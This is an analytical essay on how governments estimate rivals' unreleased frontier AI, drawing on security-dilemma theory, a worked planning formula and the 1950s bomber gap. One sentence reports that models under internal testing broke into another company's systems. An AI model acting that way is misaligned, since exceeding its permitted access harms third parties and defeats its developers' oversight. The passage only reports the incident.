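# Worst-case planning by states that cannot see a rival's most advanced AI

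## What a rival state can and cannot see of another country's AI

For most of the twentieth century, rival governments judged each other's strength by assessing ships, aircraft and missiles. They now try to assess artificial intelligence too, which is harder because the companies that build the strongest systems use them in-house before anyone outside can try them. A foreign government can buy a subscription and test the American AI systems on sale, but it cannot test the unreleased systems that the companies' own researchers are using.

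Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Internal deployment means using such a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the world's most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies developing them, and a growing number to stay there, possibly for as long as they are in use. They acknowledged that they had little evidence, and quoted the International AI Safety Report, a survey by a large group of experts, on how little the public knows about internal deployments.

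### Why companies hold models back

The most ordinary reason for keeping a model unreleased is testing. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months inside their companies before release while staff check their safety, measure their abilities and refine them. Few people object to this, and the article approves of it.

Security is a related reason to delay release. Internal models are the first to acquire abilities that help attackers as well as honest users, such as finding ways into computer systems or helping to design pathogens. A delay gives defenders time, for example by letting a cybersecurity firm with early access find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a model that would find them too.

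Cost probably matters as well, though companies talk about it less. Some experimental models occupy expensive chips for hours to work on a single problem. The result can be worth that expense to a laboratory trying to find out what is possible, even if it makes no sense as a product.

Companies also keep models private to preserve an advantage over competitors, and this reason is likely to matter more as models improve. Once a model can do part of an AI researcher's job, selling access to it gives rival laboratories the same help. In 2025 Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its private data, that only its own engineers could use. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company uses its models to speed up its own research and so extends its lead. They expect companies to offer outsiders less as this becomes more valuable. If they are right,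 the hidden part of the field will grow just when it matters most. That was a forecast, though, and companies also have a reason to release models, because they need customers. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026.

AI companies keep secrets mostly from each other, but their secrecy also limits what foreign intelligence services and, to a degree, the companies' own government can see, largely as a side effect. AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that American policymakers were "flying blind", unable to track what private laboratories had, although a federal testing centre did examine some models before release under voluntary arrangements. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, urged the US government to learn more about internal models, which they thought might be well ahead of public ones in hacking, biotechnology and AI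 research itself. A rival state that imagines Washington is hiding a secret weapon may therefore be wrong, because Washington may not know exactly what the companies have.

### How large the gap is

The clearest early example is from mathematics. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians from more than 100 countries. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects their posts. The model worked under contest conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded each proof. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42.

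In the same thread, the researcher Alexander Wei wrote that OpenAI would release GPT-5 soon, but nothing with this level of mathematical ability "for several months". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, put the wait at "many months". GPT-5 came out in early August. Anyone who tested it then, in Beijing or elsewhere, was testing a model that OpenAI had already surpassed, at least in mathematics. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inferred that GPT-5 might be significantly behind what OpenAI had internally.

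In that case OpenAI disclosed the gap itself. Noam Brown, another of its researchers, added that people at frontier laboratories usually know where the frontier is months before anyone else, but that this result was so new it surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* traced the project to a three-person team that had started only a few months before the contest. Even a foreign intelligence service with a well-placed source at OpenAI that spring could easily have missed the project.

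The second example is from the past few weeks, and the model behind it is still unreleased. The invariant subspace problem asks, roughly, whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space (a Hilbert space) must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Mathematicians had worked on it for decades. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) gives the dates. On 14 November 2026, an internal research model at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a counterexample, proving that the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and on 2 December the company posted a five-page paper along with a version that a computer can check line by line. For the eighteen days in between, the answer to a famous problem could have been known only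 inside the company.

Outsiders could check the result itself thoroughly. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how auditors rebuilt the formal proof from Anthropic's files and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. But a correct proof provides little evidence about the model that found it. Nobody can tell from the proof alone how many attempts failed first, how much the successful one cost, or whether the same model is equally good at breaking into computers.

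The gap between a model's announcement and its public release can be short. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model of that name from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on 30 September, and Kavukcuoglu announced its release to everyone only 13 days later, on 13 October. To learn how far ahead the laboratory is, a rival would want to know how long Google's own staff had been using the model before the announcement, which these dates don't show.

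### What is published, what leaks and what stays hidden

Companies publish a lot about their AI, including research papers, results such as the Anthropic proof, and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), for instance, described it as the company's most capable frontier model to date. Much of this material is detailed and, as far as anyone can tell, honest. But its value as evidence for a foreign government is limited because the company decides what to publish and when, and by the time it does, its staff may have moved on to a better model.

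Leaks and accidents reveal some of the rest, but unevenly. AI Frontiers lists several. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into the databases of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. That July a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal test had broken into another company's systems, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes.

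An outsider can learn a great deal from one of these episodes and still get a distorted picture. Accidents reveal models that did something alarming, but not those that disappointed their makers. Leaks also go out of date, so knowing that xAI had 52 internal models in July 2025 is not much help in working out what it has now.

The best indication of what stays hidden comes from people who were given access. In autumn 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions openly. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".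 METR had kept the right to disclose that cuts had been made, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing.

Full access did not settle the matter either. METR reports that much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about how to put it together. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 times to 3 times. At the low end, a year's work gets Anthropic about sixteen months of progress at the old pace, and at the high end it gets three years' worth, so a cautious analyst and an anxious one could both cite the report to support their views.

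### When official statements leave the picture unclear

One might hope that the companies' own statements would narrow things down. Google DeepMind's statements of October and November 2026 suggest otherwise.

The October statement is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose first finding on this subject is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The second finding is that parts of the research are being automated while people remain involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

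In an interview published on 29 November, a newspaper paraphrased Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, as saying that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term refers to AI systems helping to design, train and debug their successors. The remark reached Chinese readers the same day in 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), whose headline translates as "Google DeepMind: recursive self-improvement drives leap in model capabilities".

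Both statements could be true. AI might help a good deal with parts of the work while the slowest steps keep the whole process at about its old speed. Things might also have changed between the period the report covers and late November. Or "major factor" might be an executive's exaggeration in an interview. An analyst in a foreign ministry has no obvious way to tell which explanation is right, and the answer matters because it bears on whether Google is improving steadily or has started to pull away.

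Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing makes this harder still. In it, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, as quoted in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is roughly twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. So within about a month, one leading American laboratory reported no significant acceleration and another reported that a doubling might be close. Perhaps Anthropic was far ahead by then, or perhaps the two companies were measuring different things.

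### Estimates and attacks

By comparison, the weapons that intelligence services learned their trade on could in principle be counted. Bombers are large and stand on airfields, so an outsider with good enough photographs can count them and work out roughly what the fleet could do from the range and load of one aircraft. A long-range missile needs somewhere to launch from, and its owners have to test-fly it before they can rely on it. Closed countries made this counting difficult in practice.

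A model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy quickly, and the building it runs in looks the same from above whether the best model inside is this year's or last year's. A government knows how many bombers it has, but AI developers are often unsure what they have built, so even a spy who obtained their internal records might find only disagreement. The olympiad result surprised many of OpenAI's own staff, and Anthropic's researchers could not agree on how to interpret their own evidence.

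When a government cannot observe something directly, it asks its intelligence services to estimate, from incomplete evidence, what a rival has, what it will have later or what it means to do. In the United States, the most formal kind of estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a written document that gives the intelligence agencies' agreed judgement and records any dissents. An estimate is inflated if it is higher than the evidence available at the time supported. An estimate that turns out too high is not necessarily inflated, because a careful judgement can also be wrong. Worst-case planning means preparing for the most dangerous capability a rival might plausibly have instead of the most likely one, and a defence ministry can do this even when its estimate is not inflated.

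A pre-emptive attack is one a state makes because it believes its rival is about to strike, such as disabling a data centre when an attack from it seems hours away. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that rival is imminent, such as sabotaging a data centre for fear of the model it might produce next year. Hidden AI progress mainly raises worries of the preventive kind, because the fear is usually of falling behind for good. It can also contribute to a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind.

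It remains unclear whether being unable to see a rival's most advanced AI raises a state's estimates of the rival's capabilities, and whether higher estimates lead states to attack. Estimates could rise without leading to an attack, because a government that badly overrates its rival can still respond by spending more, stealing what it lacks, negotiating or waiting. They may also not rise at all, because an intelligence service with no evidence of a hidden model may ignore the possibility and report only on the models that are for sale.

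## Why a state that cannot see may assume the worst

The standard account of why states fear what they cannot verify dates from the start of the nuclear age. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist John Herz (1950) described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst", so they gather power too, even if no group is an aggressor. Herz thought this pattern was as old as human society and saw the atomic stand-off of his day as its extreme case.

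### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when this trap is severe and when it is mild. States often endanger one another by protecting themselves, whereas people within a country rarely do so when they take precautions such as putting bars on their windows. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that big could also seize German colonies and stop German trade, whatever the British intended.

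Jervis argued that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that holds back while its rival arms may lose a great deal, so it arms even if it would prefer that neither did. He quoted a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built a line alone, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning that both might decide not to.

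States with a margin of safety can risk waiting. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could tolerate a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Russians built it first, catastrophe was "all but certain". As Jervis tells it, the two camps disagreed about how bad coming second would be, which is a separate question from how fast Soviet physicists were progressing.

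He then identified two conditions that make the dilemma better or worse. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. The second is whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones. A fortress cannot move into another country, so a neighbour can usually watch one being built without much alarm, but a tank can be used for both attack and defence. Combining the two conditions gives four possible worlds.

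| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous. Even a contented state arms like an aggressor, and in a crisis it pays to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists, but one state's gain in safety costs the others less. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| Attack and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Contented states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of them. | Doubly stable. Contented states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

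Technical details can move a rivalry from one of Jervis's worlds to another. A land-based nuclear missile can hit a city in retaliation or an enemy missile in a first strike, so each new one worries the other side. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were not suited to hunting other submarines. Jervis concluded that if both sides relied on them, neither would need to respond when the other built more.

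The theory can also mislead. Jervis warned that a government too alert to the security dilemma may mistake a real aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as he thought Britain had done with Hitler. Gavin notes in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If he was right, it may not explain the rivalry between the United States and China either.

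### Where a hidden model falls

A general-purpose AI model is very hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on the race to build AGI (an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and spread throughout the economy. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also see industrial and military secrets. They think governments could make the two uses easier to tell apart, for instance by requiring military systems to use distinct hardware, but that only helps with systems a rival gets to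 inspect.

Secrecy also takes away warning time. Contented states can relax in the bottom row of the table because an aggressor must first build offensive weapons, which takes time and is hard to hide. But the owner of an unreleased model can switch it from repairing software to attacking software by changing its instructions.

Other states cannot tell whether a hidden model is meant for attack or defence, and it is disputed whether such a model gives attack the advantage. The case that it does rests largely on the head start. If an unreleased model finds weaknesses unknown to others, its owner can fix them at home and exploit them abroad until the rest of the world catches up. Brundage adds a nuclear version, in which a state feels it has to strike first because it believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

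James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI could produce that situation. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would need a hugely complicated plan to work the first time, without realistic rehearsal, against a defender that can use decoys, vary its movements at random and cut its systems off from outside networks. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, because the United States has its nuclear deterrent. This fits Jervis's own view of nuclear weapons. He thought there was no defence against them, but that the effect was much the same as if defence had the advantage, because the attacker would face destruction in turn.

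Fearon seems to be right about all-out nuclear attack, but his argument applies less well to espionage, sabotage or theft. A mistaken belief can also be enough to start a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. In 1914 trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, but Europe's leaders believed the advantage lay with attack and raced to mobilise. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who studies how beliefs about attack and defence lead to war, thinks controlling such illusions is the more urgent problem but admits that their causes are unclear. Outsiders can easily form false beliefs about a model they cannot test, and Kreps, who applies Jervis's work to AI, thinks the period of uncertainty is more dangerous than the arrival of AGI.

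### Estimates, plans and sales pitches

Suppose a government paper estimates that a rival's hidden models are eleven months ahead of any domestic model. The government could have reached that number in more than one way, and critics of intelligence services often confuse them.

Fear or a poor method may have led the analysts to believe eleven months when the evidence pointed to about four. In that case, their estimate was biased but sincere, and better analysis would have corrected it.

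Or the number may reflect cautious planning, with nobody believing anything the evidence doesn't support. Analysts report four months as their best guess, and ministers decide to prepare for eleven because being unprepared would be much worse than wasting some money.

It could also be a deliberate exaggeration. A service chief who wants more computers might tell a budget committee eleven months, even though he has read the estimate of four.

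All three look alike from the outside. Hindsight doesn't help much, because a reasonable judgement can still turn out wrong, as Friedman (2025) points out in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*. The best evidence is what people wrote at the time. If they recorded an estimate of four months, with an honest range, alongside a plan for eleven, that is a sign of caution. If they privately estimated four months but publicly said eleven without explaining the difference, that looks more like salesmanship.

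### The arithmetic of a cautious plan

An honest state can go surprisingly far toward assuming the worst. Suppose a government must prepare for a rival's lead of q months, and must choose q without knowing the real lead. Each month by which the real lead exceeds q causes a loss of u, and each month by which it falls short of q causes a loss of o.

Now imagine raising q slightly. F(q) stands for the probability, in the government's own judgement, that the real lead is below q. In that case the increase is wasted, at a cost of o per month. With probability 1 − F(q) the real lead is larger, and the increase saves u per month. It pays to keep raising q as long as u × (1 − F(q)) is greater than o × F(q). The two sides balance where

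F(q) = u / (u + o).

The best plan is therefore the lead that the government thinks has a u/(u + o) chance of being enough. This is known as the newsvendor problem. A seller who loses little on an unsold newspaper but a lot on a missed customer should order more copies than he expects to sell.

Here is an invented example. A government judges that a month of underestimation costs nine times as much as a month of overestimation, so u is 9, o is 1, and it should plan for the 90th percentile of its belief. Its median guess is that the rival leads by 4 months. Its uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which never goes below zero and has a long tail of large values. (That leaves out the possibility that the rival is behind, which a real analyst should consider.)

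The width of the curve depends on its spread, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the lead. With a spread of 0.8, the government puts about two-thirds of its belief between 1.8 and 8.9 months, and the 90th percentile is 4 × e^(0.8 × 1.28), or about 11 months. If inspectors or a well-placed source bring the spread down to 0.3, two-thirds of the belief lies between about 3 and 5.4 months, and the lead the government plans for falls to about 6 months. The median is still 4 months, so the government has no new reason to think the rival is weaker, but it can drop almost half of its preparations. Jervis made a similar case for inspection, arguing that it meets much of a state's need to guard against future threats.

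If this government's wider range of estimates is well calibrated, it will find nine times out of ten that it prepared for a bigger lead than the rival had. A historian who looked only at the outcomes could easily accuse it of inflating the threat.

The government is most likely to get o wrong. Ministers will count money and computer chips, but o should also include the harm done if the rival notices the preparations and speeds up in reply. Jervis observed that statesmen who don't understand the security dilemma think arming costs them only money. If the true value of o in the example is 3, the government should plan for the 75th percentile, which lowers the figure from 11 months to about 7. A state that ignores how its preparations affect others will prepare too much even if its estimate is perfect.

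The assumption that harm grows in a straight line with the length of a lead is also a simplification, and it may have the opposite effect. Some people fear that a large enough lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one state could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A government that shares this fear would expect the later months of a rival's lead to do far more harm than the early ones, so it should plan for a longer lead.

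All of this assumes that planners add caution once, at the end, but in a bureaucracy every office can add its own. Suppose an analyst estimates a lead of 4 months. Her agency adds 30% to be safe, the defence ministry adds 30% to the agency's figure, and the leader's advisers add another 30% to the ministry's. The leader sees nearly 9 months and takes it for the best guess. If planners then treat that figure as the median and apply the same rule with the same wide spread, they will prepare for a lead of about two years. The estimate is inflated even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. To avoid this, each office should pass on the median and the range, and leave the margin to whoever makes the plan.

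### What else pushes estimates up

People also worry about blame. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, notes that the public remembers failures like Pearl Harbor, while a successful warning can go unnoticed even inside the government, because one can rarely prove that a forecast prevented a disaster. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, quotes the scholar Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because surprise is gone, their correct warning looks like a mistake. An agency that missed a rival's AI breakthrough would probably face an inquiry, while one that warned for years about a model that never existed could say that its warnings had kept the country alert. So u may be even larger for the analyst personally than for the country.

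Military services have interests of their own, and a service that wants money has little reason to ask which shortfalls against a rival matter. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained, in a remark that Jervis quotes, that every five years or so he found "a new sphere which we have got to guard" to protect the gateways of India, and that the General Staff kept moving those gateways further from India. *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, lists things the United States might be short of compared with China, including a hypersonic missile gap, a cobalt gap and an "artificial intelligence gap". It argues that people treat any shortfall as a threat to survival without asking which ones matter.

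These interests can also push estimates down, since a military service that needs to show it is winning has a reason to report a small enemy. In 1975 Sam Adams, a former CIA analyst, accused the American military of undercounting enemy troops in Vietnam.

Not knowing what a rival intends adds a subtler pressure. Planners often prefer to judge what it can do, since intentions change. As Jervis points out, leaders who are content with things as they are cannot bind their successors. But someone still has to judge intentions, and *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) examines how they do it, using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. It covers British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

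The cases best fit what Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention. Intelligence organisations inferred intentions from the rival's military inventory because they gave priority to studying it and knew it well. Political leaders relied more on their own expectations and on vivid impressions, such as those from meeting the rival's leaders, and sometimes ignored more reliable but less vivid evidence.

If the same habits carry over to AI, intelligence services will count what they can, such as chips, electricity and data centres. Those counts help analysts estimate what a rival could train, but not what it has trained or why. Analysts used to inferring intentions from inventories may still see a large stock of chips as a threat. Leaders could be more relaxed or more frightened than their services, depending on whom they have met and what they already believe. Yarhi-Milo expects leaders who start out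 hawkish to explain away reassuring behaviour as deception or self-interest. An honest report of slow progress from a laboratory might not reassure them.

### Why the unseen may count for nothing

There are equally good reasons to expect estimates that are too low. The simplest is that intelligence services report on evidence, and a hidden model may leave hardly any. If an analyst suspects that such a model exists but has no source, a reviewer may well cut the claim as speculation.

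In the example, this amounts to cutting off the long tail of the curve. The spread shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3, and the state plans for a lead of 6 months instead of 11. The inspectors' visit had the same effect, but this time nobody has learned anything. If three successive offices each cut the estimate of the rival's lead by 30% because it seems speculative, the leader will read that the rival is about 1.4 months ahead.

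Good evidence may not help either. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) draws from Betts's work the paradox that major intelligence failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always in the system beforehand. Betts mostly blamed the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. Before the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, officials disregarded warning signs because the signs contradicted finished reports that played down the chance of war. *Strategic Blindness*, an essay on leaders who ignored warnings, describes the same problem before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israel's leaders had detailed intelligence about the plans and even discussed plausible worst cases, but could not believe that Hamas would act.

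Analysts also expect tomorrow to resemble today, and most of the time they are right. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who reputedly served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worriers came to him with predictions of war, and he always denied them. He boasted that he had been wrong only twice, an excellent record by the usual measures, but he had missed both world wars. In a later book, quoted by FAS (2007), Betts wrote that experts usually predict better than people who know less, but that non-experts may do better in unusual situations. Someone who forecasts a laboratory's hidden models from its past releases will probably do well in most months, but would have struggled to predict OpenAI's olympiad result.

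Officials are also blamed for false alarms. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an attack more likely than it later did in October, but none came. According to Betts, David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility by being wrong in May and could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers when he was right. An official in that position has more to lose from a false alarm than from a missed threat. If a false alarm hurts him four times as much, u is 1 and o is 4, and the formula gives the 20th percentile. With the same wide curve and the same median of 4 months, he will want to defend a figure of about 2 months.

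Finally, analysts fill gaps in their knowledge of a rival with what they know about their own side. A ministry's AI advisers tend to come from the country's own laboratories. If those laboratories are short of chips, the advisers may find it hard to imagine a company using large numbers of them on experiments, and if AI has not sped up their own research, they may not believe that it has sped up a competitor's. The same habit can also lead them to overestimate a rival, since officials who hide their own best systems will suspect everyone else of doing so.

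Theory alone cannot show which of these pressures is stronger. The answer may vary by period, since American estimates of Soviet forces were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Neither a state's own limits nor its fears are a good guide to a rival's limits.

### Worst-case planning as policy

If governments tend to ignore what they cannot see, deliberately assuming the worst looks like a sensible correction. Betts listed worst-case analysis among the most common proposals for preventing intelligence failures, but he thought each of them either was impractical for busy leaders or created new problems while solving old ones.

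Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue for worst-case planning. Their argument is milder than the title, which might suggest assuming that rivals have the most frightening model imaginable. They recall how the attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American administration's plans. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take and had to improvise.

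Chorev and Predd expect AI to bring even greater disruption, and accept that nobody can know its exact path. They want officials to debate competing strategies "with humility and caution", prepare for trade-offs, and find practical steps that reduce risks and make the United States more competitive. Their advice is for both AI skeptics and enthusiasts. Officials can prepare in this way without raising their estimates of what China has.

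Preparations are easiest to justify when they do little harm if the threat never appears. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* raises the question of which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears. For such investments, o is close to zero, so u/(u + o) is close to 1 and a government loses little by preparing for nearly the worst it can imagine. Mueller writes that most measures to protect a country's AI facilities provide little offensive power, so they need not frighten a rival into responding.

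Sabotaging a rival's data centre is very different, because if the feared model was never there, the attacker has risked a war for nothing. In that case o is enormous. A government could sensibly assume an eleven-month lead when deciding how well to guard its own laboratories, and a lead of four months or less when considering an attack on someone else's. The danger is that someone later uses the eleven-month figure to argue for sabotage without explaining that it was a safety margin.

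## The bomber gap, 1954–1957

In the mid-1950s American intelligence had to estimate the size of a Soviet bomber fleet it could hardly see. Foreigners could not visit Soviet bomber bases or aircraft factories, and in 1953 the best photographs of the country's interior were still those the German air force had taken during the Second World War. Once or twice a year, however, the Soviet air force flew its newest aircraft over Moscow, where American military attachés counted them. By 1955 analysts in Washington were forecasting that the Soviet Union would have about 700 heavy bombers by 1959, but the actual fleet was less than a third of that size.

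American politicians expected the Soviet Union to gain a lead in bombers, which they called the "bomber gap". The declassified estimates don't fully support either of the common claims that a Soviet trick caused this mistaken expectation and that a spy plane corrected it.

### How one bomber became hundreds

The bomber gap scare followed an American underestimate of Soviet weapons progress. In early 1953 American officials believed they were about three years ahead in bombers, and President Eisenhower proposed a $5 billion cut in the defence budget, mostly from the Air Force. That August the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb, less than a year after the first American test. Most analysts had thought the Soviets were about five years behind. Eisenhower sped up production of the B-52, the new American long-range jet bomber, and asked how many bombers the Soviets could send against the United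 States. Having just underestimated the Soviets, analysts had little reason to give a low number.

The CIA's *History of OSR*, an account of the agency's military analysts, describes the early estimates of Soviet bomber strength. In a special estimate in 1954, Air Force intelligence expected the Soviets to rely on turboprop bombers and thought they could have 500 by 1957. That April, attachés saw a single M-4, a four-engined jet that NATO called the Bison, rehearsing for the May Day parade. The Air Force promptly decided that the Bison would be the main Soviet bomber, forecast 250 of them by 1959, and largely dropped the turboprops from its forecast. In early 1955, analysts identified the factory that made Bisons, at Fili in Moscow, and attachés saw up to 12 in the May Day rehearsals. The Air Force concluded that mass production had begun.

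The forecast of 700 is in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960*, a National Intelligence Estimate dated 17 May 1955. It estimated that the Soviet Union had 20 jet and 20 turboprop heavy bombers in mid-1955 and would have 400 and 300 by mid-1959. In a note under the table, the analysts admitted that they had no firm intelligence on how the Soviets planned to divide their long-range force among types of aircraft. They instead made three assumptions: the total number of aircraft in long-range units would stay the same, the new turboprop (the Tu-95, or Bear) was already in mass production, and the Soviet Union was making a major effort to build a massive intercontinental force.

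The first assumption affected the forecast more than it might seem to. In mid-1955 the long-range units had places for 1,400 aircraft: 1,160 old piston-engined bombers copied from the American B-29, 200 medium jets, and the 40 heavy bombers. The forecast for mid-1960 was also 1,400, made up of 700 medium jets and 700 heavy bombers. The analysts had kept the existing total, retired the old aircraft, and split the whole future force equally between the other two types. The third assumption was therefore close to being the conclusion, and the figure of 700 heavy bombers owed little to watching Soviet factories build them.

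Analysts used the same reasoning the following March, in an estimate reprinted in the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. They put current strength at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears and again forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. Including medium bombers, the forecast again totaled 1,400. They wrote that they lacked enough intelligence to estimate the planned size of this future force "with a confidence that satisfies us", but they still gave a single number for each type rather than a range.

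A forecast like this also depends on how fast factories can build. The Air Force believed that the Fili factory could turn out 15 Bisons a month, enough to build 400 in little more than two years. The CIA later put the rate at three or four a month, at which 400 would take eight to eleven years. Aircraft makers expect to speed up with practice. On a typical learning curve, each doubling of the total built cuts the labour needed for the next aircraft by about a fifth. An analyst who thinks a factory is at the start of such a curve can take a dozen bombers for the first of hundreds, when they may be a large share of what the factory will build for years.

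### Did the same bombers fly past twice?

According to the popular story, the Soviets fooled the attachés at the Aviation Day display in July 1955. Ten Bisons flew over the reviewing stand, circled out of sight and came back in a different formation, so observers counted at least 20. Since an air force can rarely get all its aircraft into the air at once, analysts could assume a total of up to 40.

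*The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, by CIA historians, gives roughly that account, but says only that the planes "appear to have been the same 10 aircraft". It relies on a book by the scholar Lawrence Freedman and cites no Soviet order or pilot's account. It adds that the ten were probably every Bison the Soviets had built, which fits poorly with the 12 that attachés may have seen that spring. Other versions have more than 30 sightings, spread over the spring and summer. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) presents the display as a classic deliberate deception. That may be right, and a circling formation would explain the high counts, but the evidence for a planned trick is secondhand.

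Even if the story is true, the fly-past did not produce the forecast. Two months before Aviation Day, analysts predicted 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959, and eight months after it they predicted the same numbers. The earlier figures were for authorised strength and the later ones for actual strength, but analysts expected the two to converge. The May estimate had also assumed that the Bear was already in mass production, though Americans first saw it at the display. The fly-past's main effect was probably to make an existing forecast more believable.

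### The Air Force, the CIA and the Senate

The Air Force stood to benefit from a high estimate of the Soviet bomber fleet, because it wanted more B-52s and had recently faced a large budget cut. That doesn't mean its officers were lying. Two former CIA managers interviewed for the agency's history thought it prudent and understandable for the Pentagon to lean toward the worst case, since its job is to win wars. But the Air Force supplied the estimate as well as the plan, so readers received its cautious assumptions as a prediction.

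The CIA had interests too. Its economists were trying to win a role in military analysis, which the armed services regarded as their own, and a lower estimate suited a president who wanted to restrain spending. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, also favoured lower numbers. The CIA's history relies heavily on the recollections of its own former staff, so its favourable account of them warrants a little caution. Still, the lower bomber estimates were closer to the truth.

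The CIA tried to work out what the factories had actually produced. In early 1955, Randolph Payne, an aeronautical engineer who had worked for Lockheed, developed a way of estimating Soviet bomber production with help from American aircraft companies. His branch used serial numbers as one clue. If a factory numbers its aircraft in order, even a small sample gives some indication of the total. For example, if the highest of 12 randomly observed serial numbers is 38, a standard estimate adds the average gap between the numbers to the highest one, giving 38 + (38/12 − 1), or about 40 aircraft. Real serial numbers were harder to interpret. When attachés collected new ones at the May Day rehearsals in 1956, the Air Force and the CIA drew different conclusions from them. They also disagreed about how many factories were making heavy bombers.

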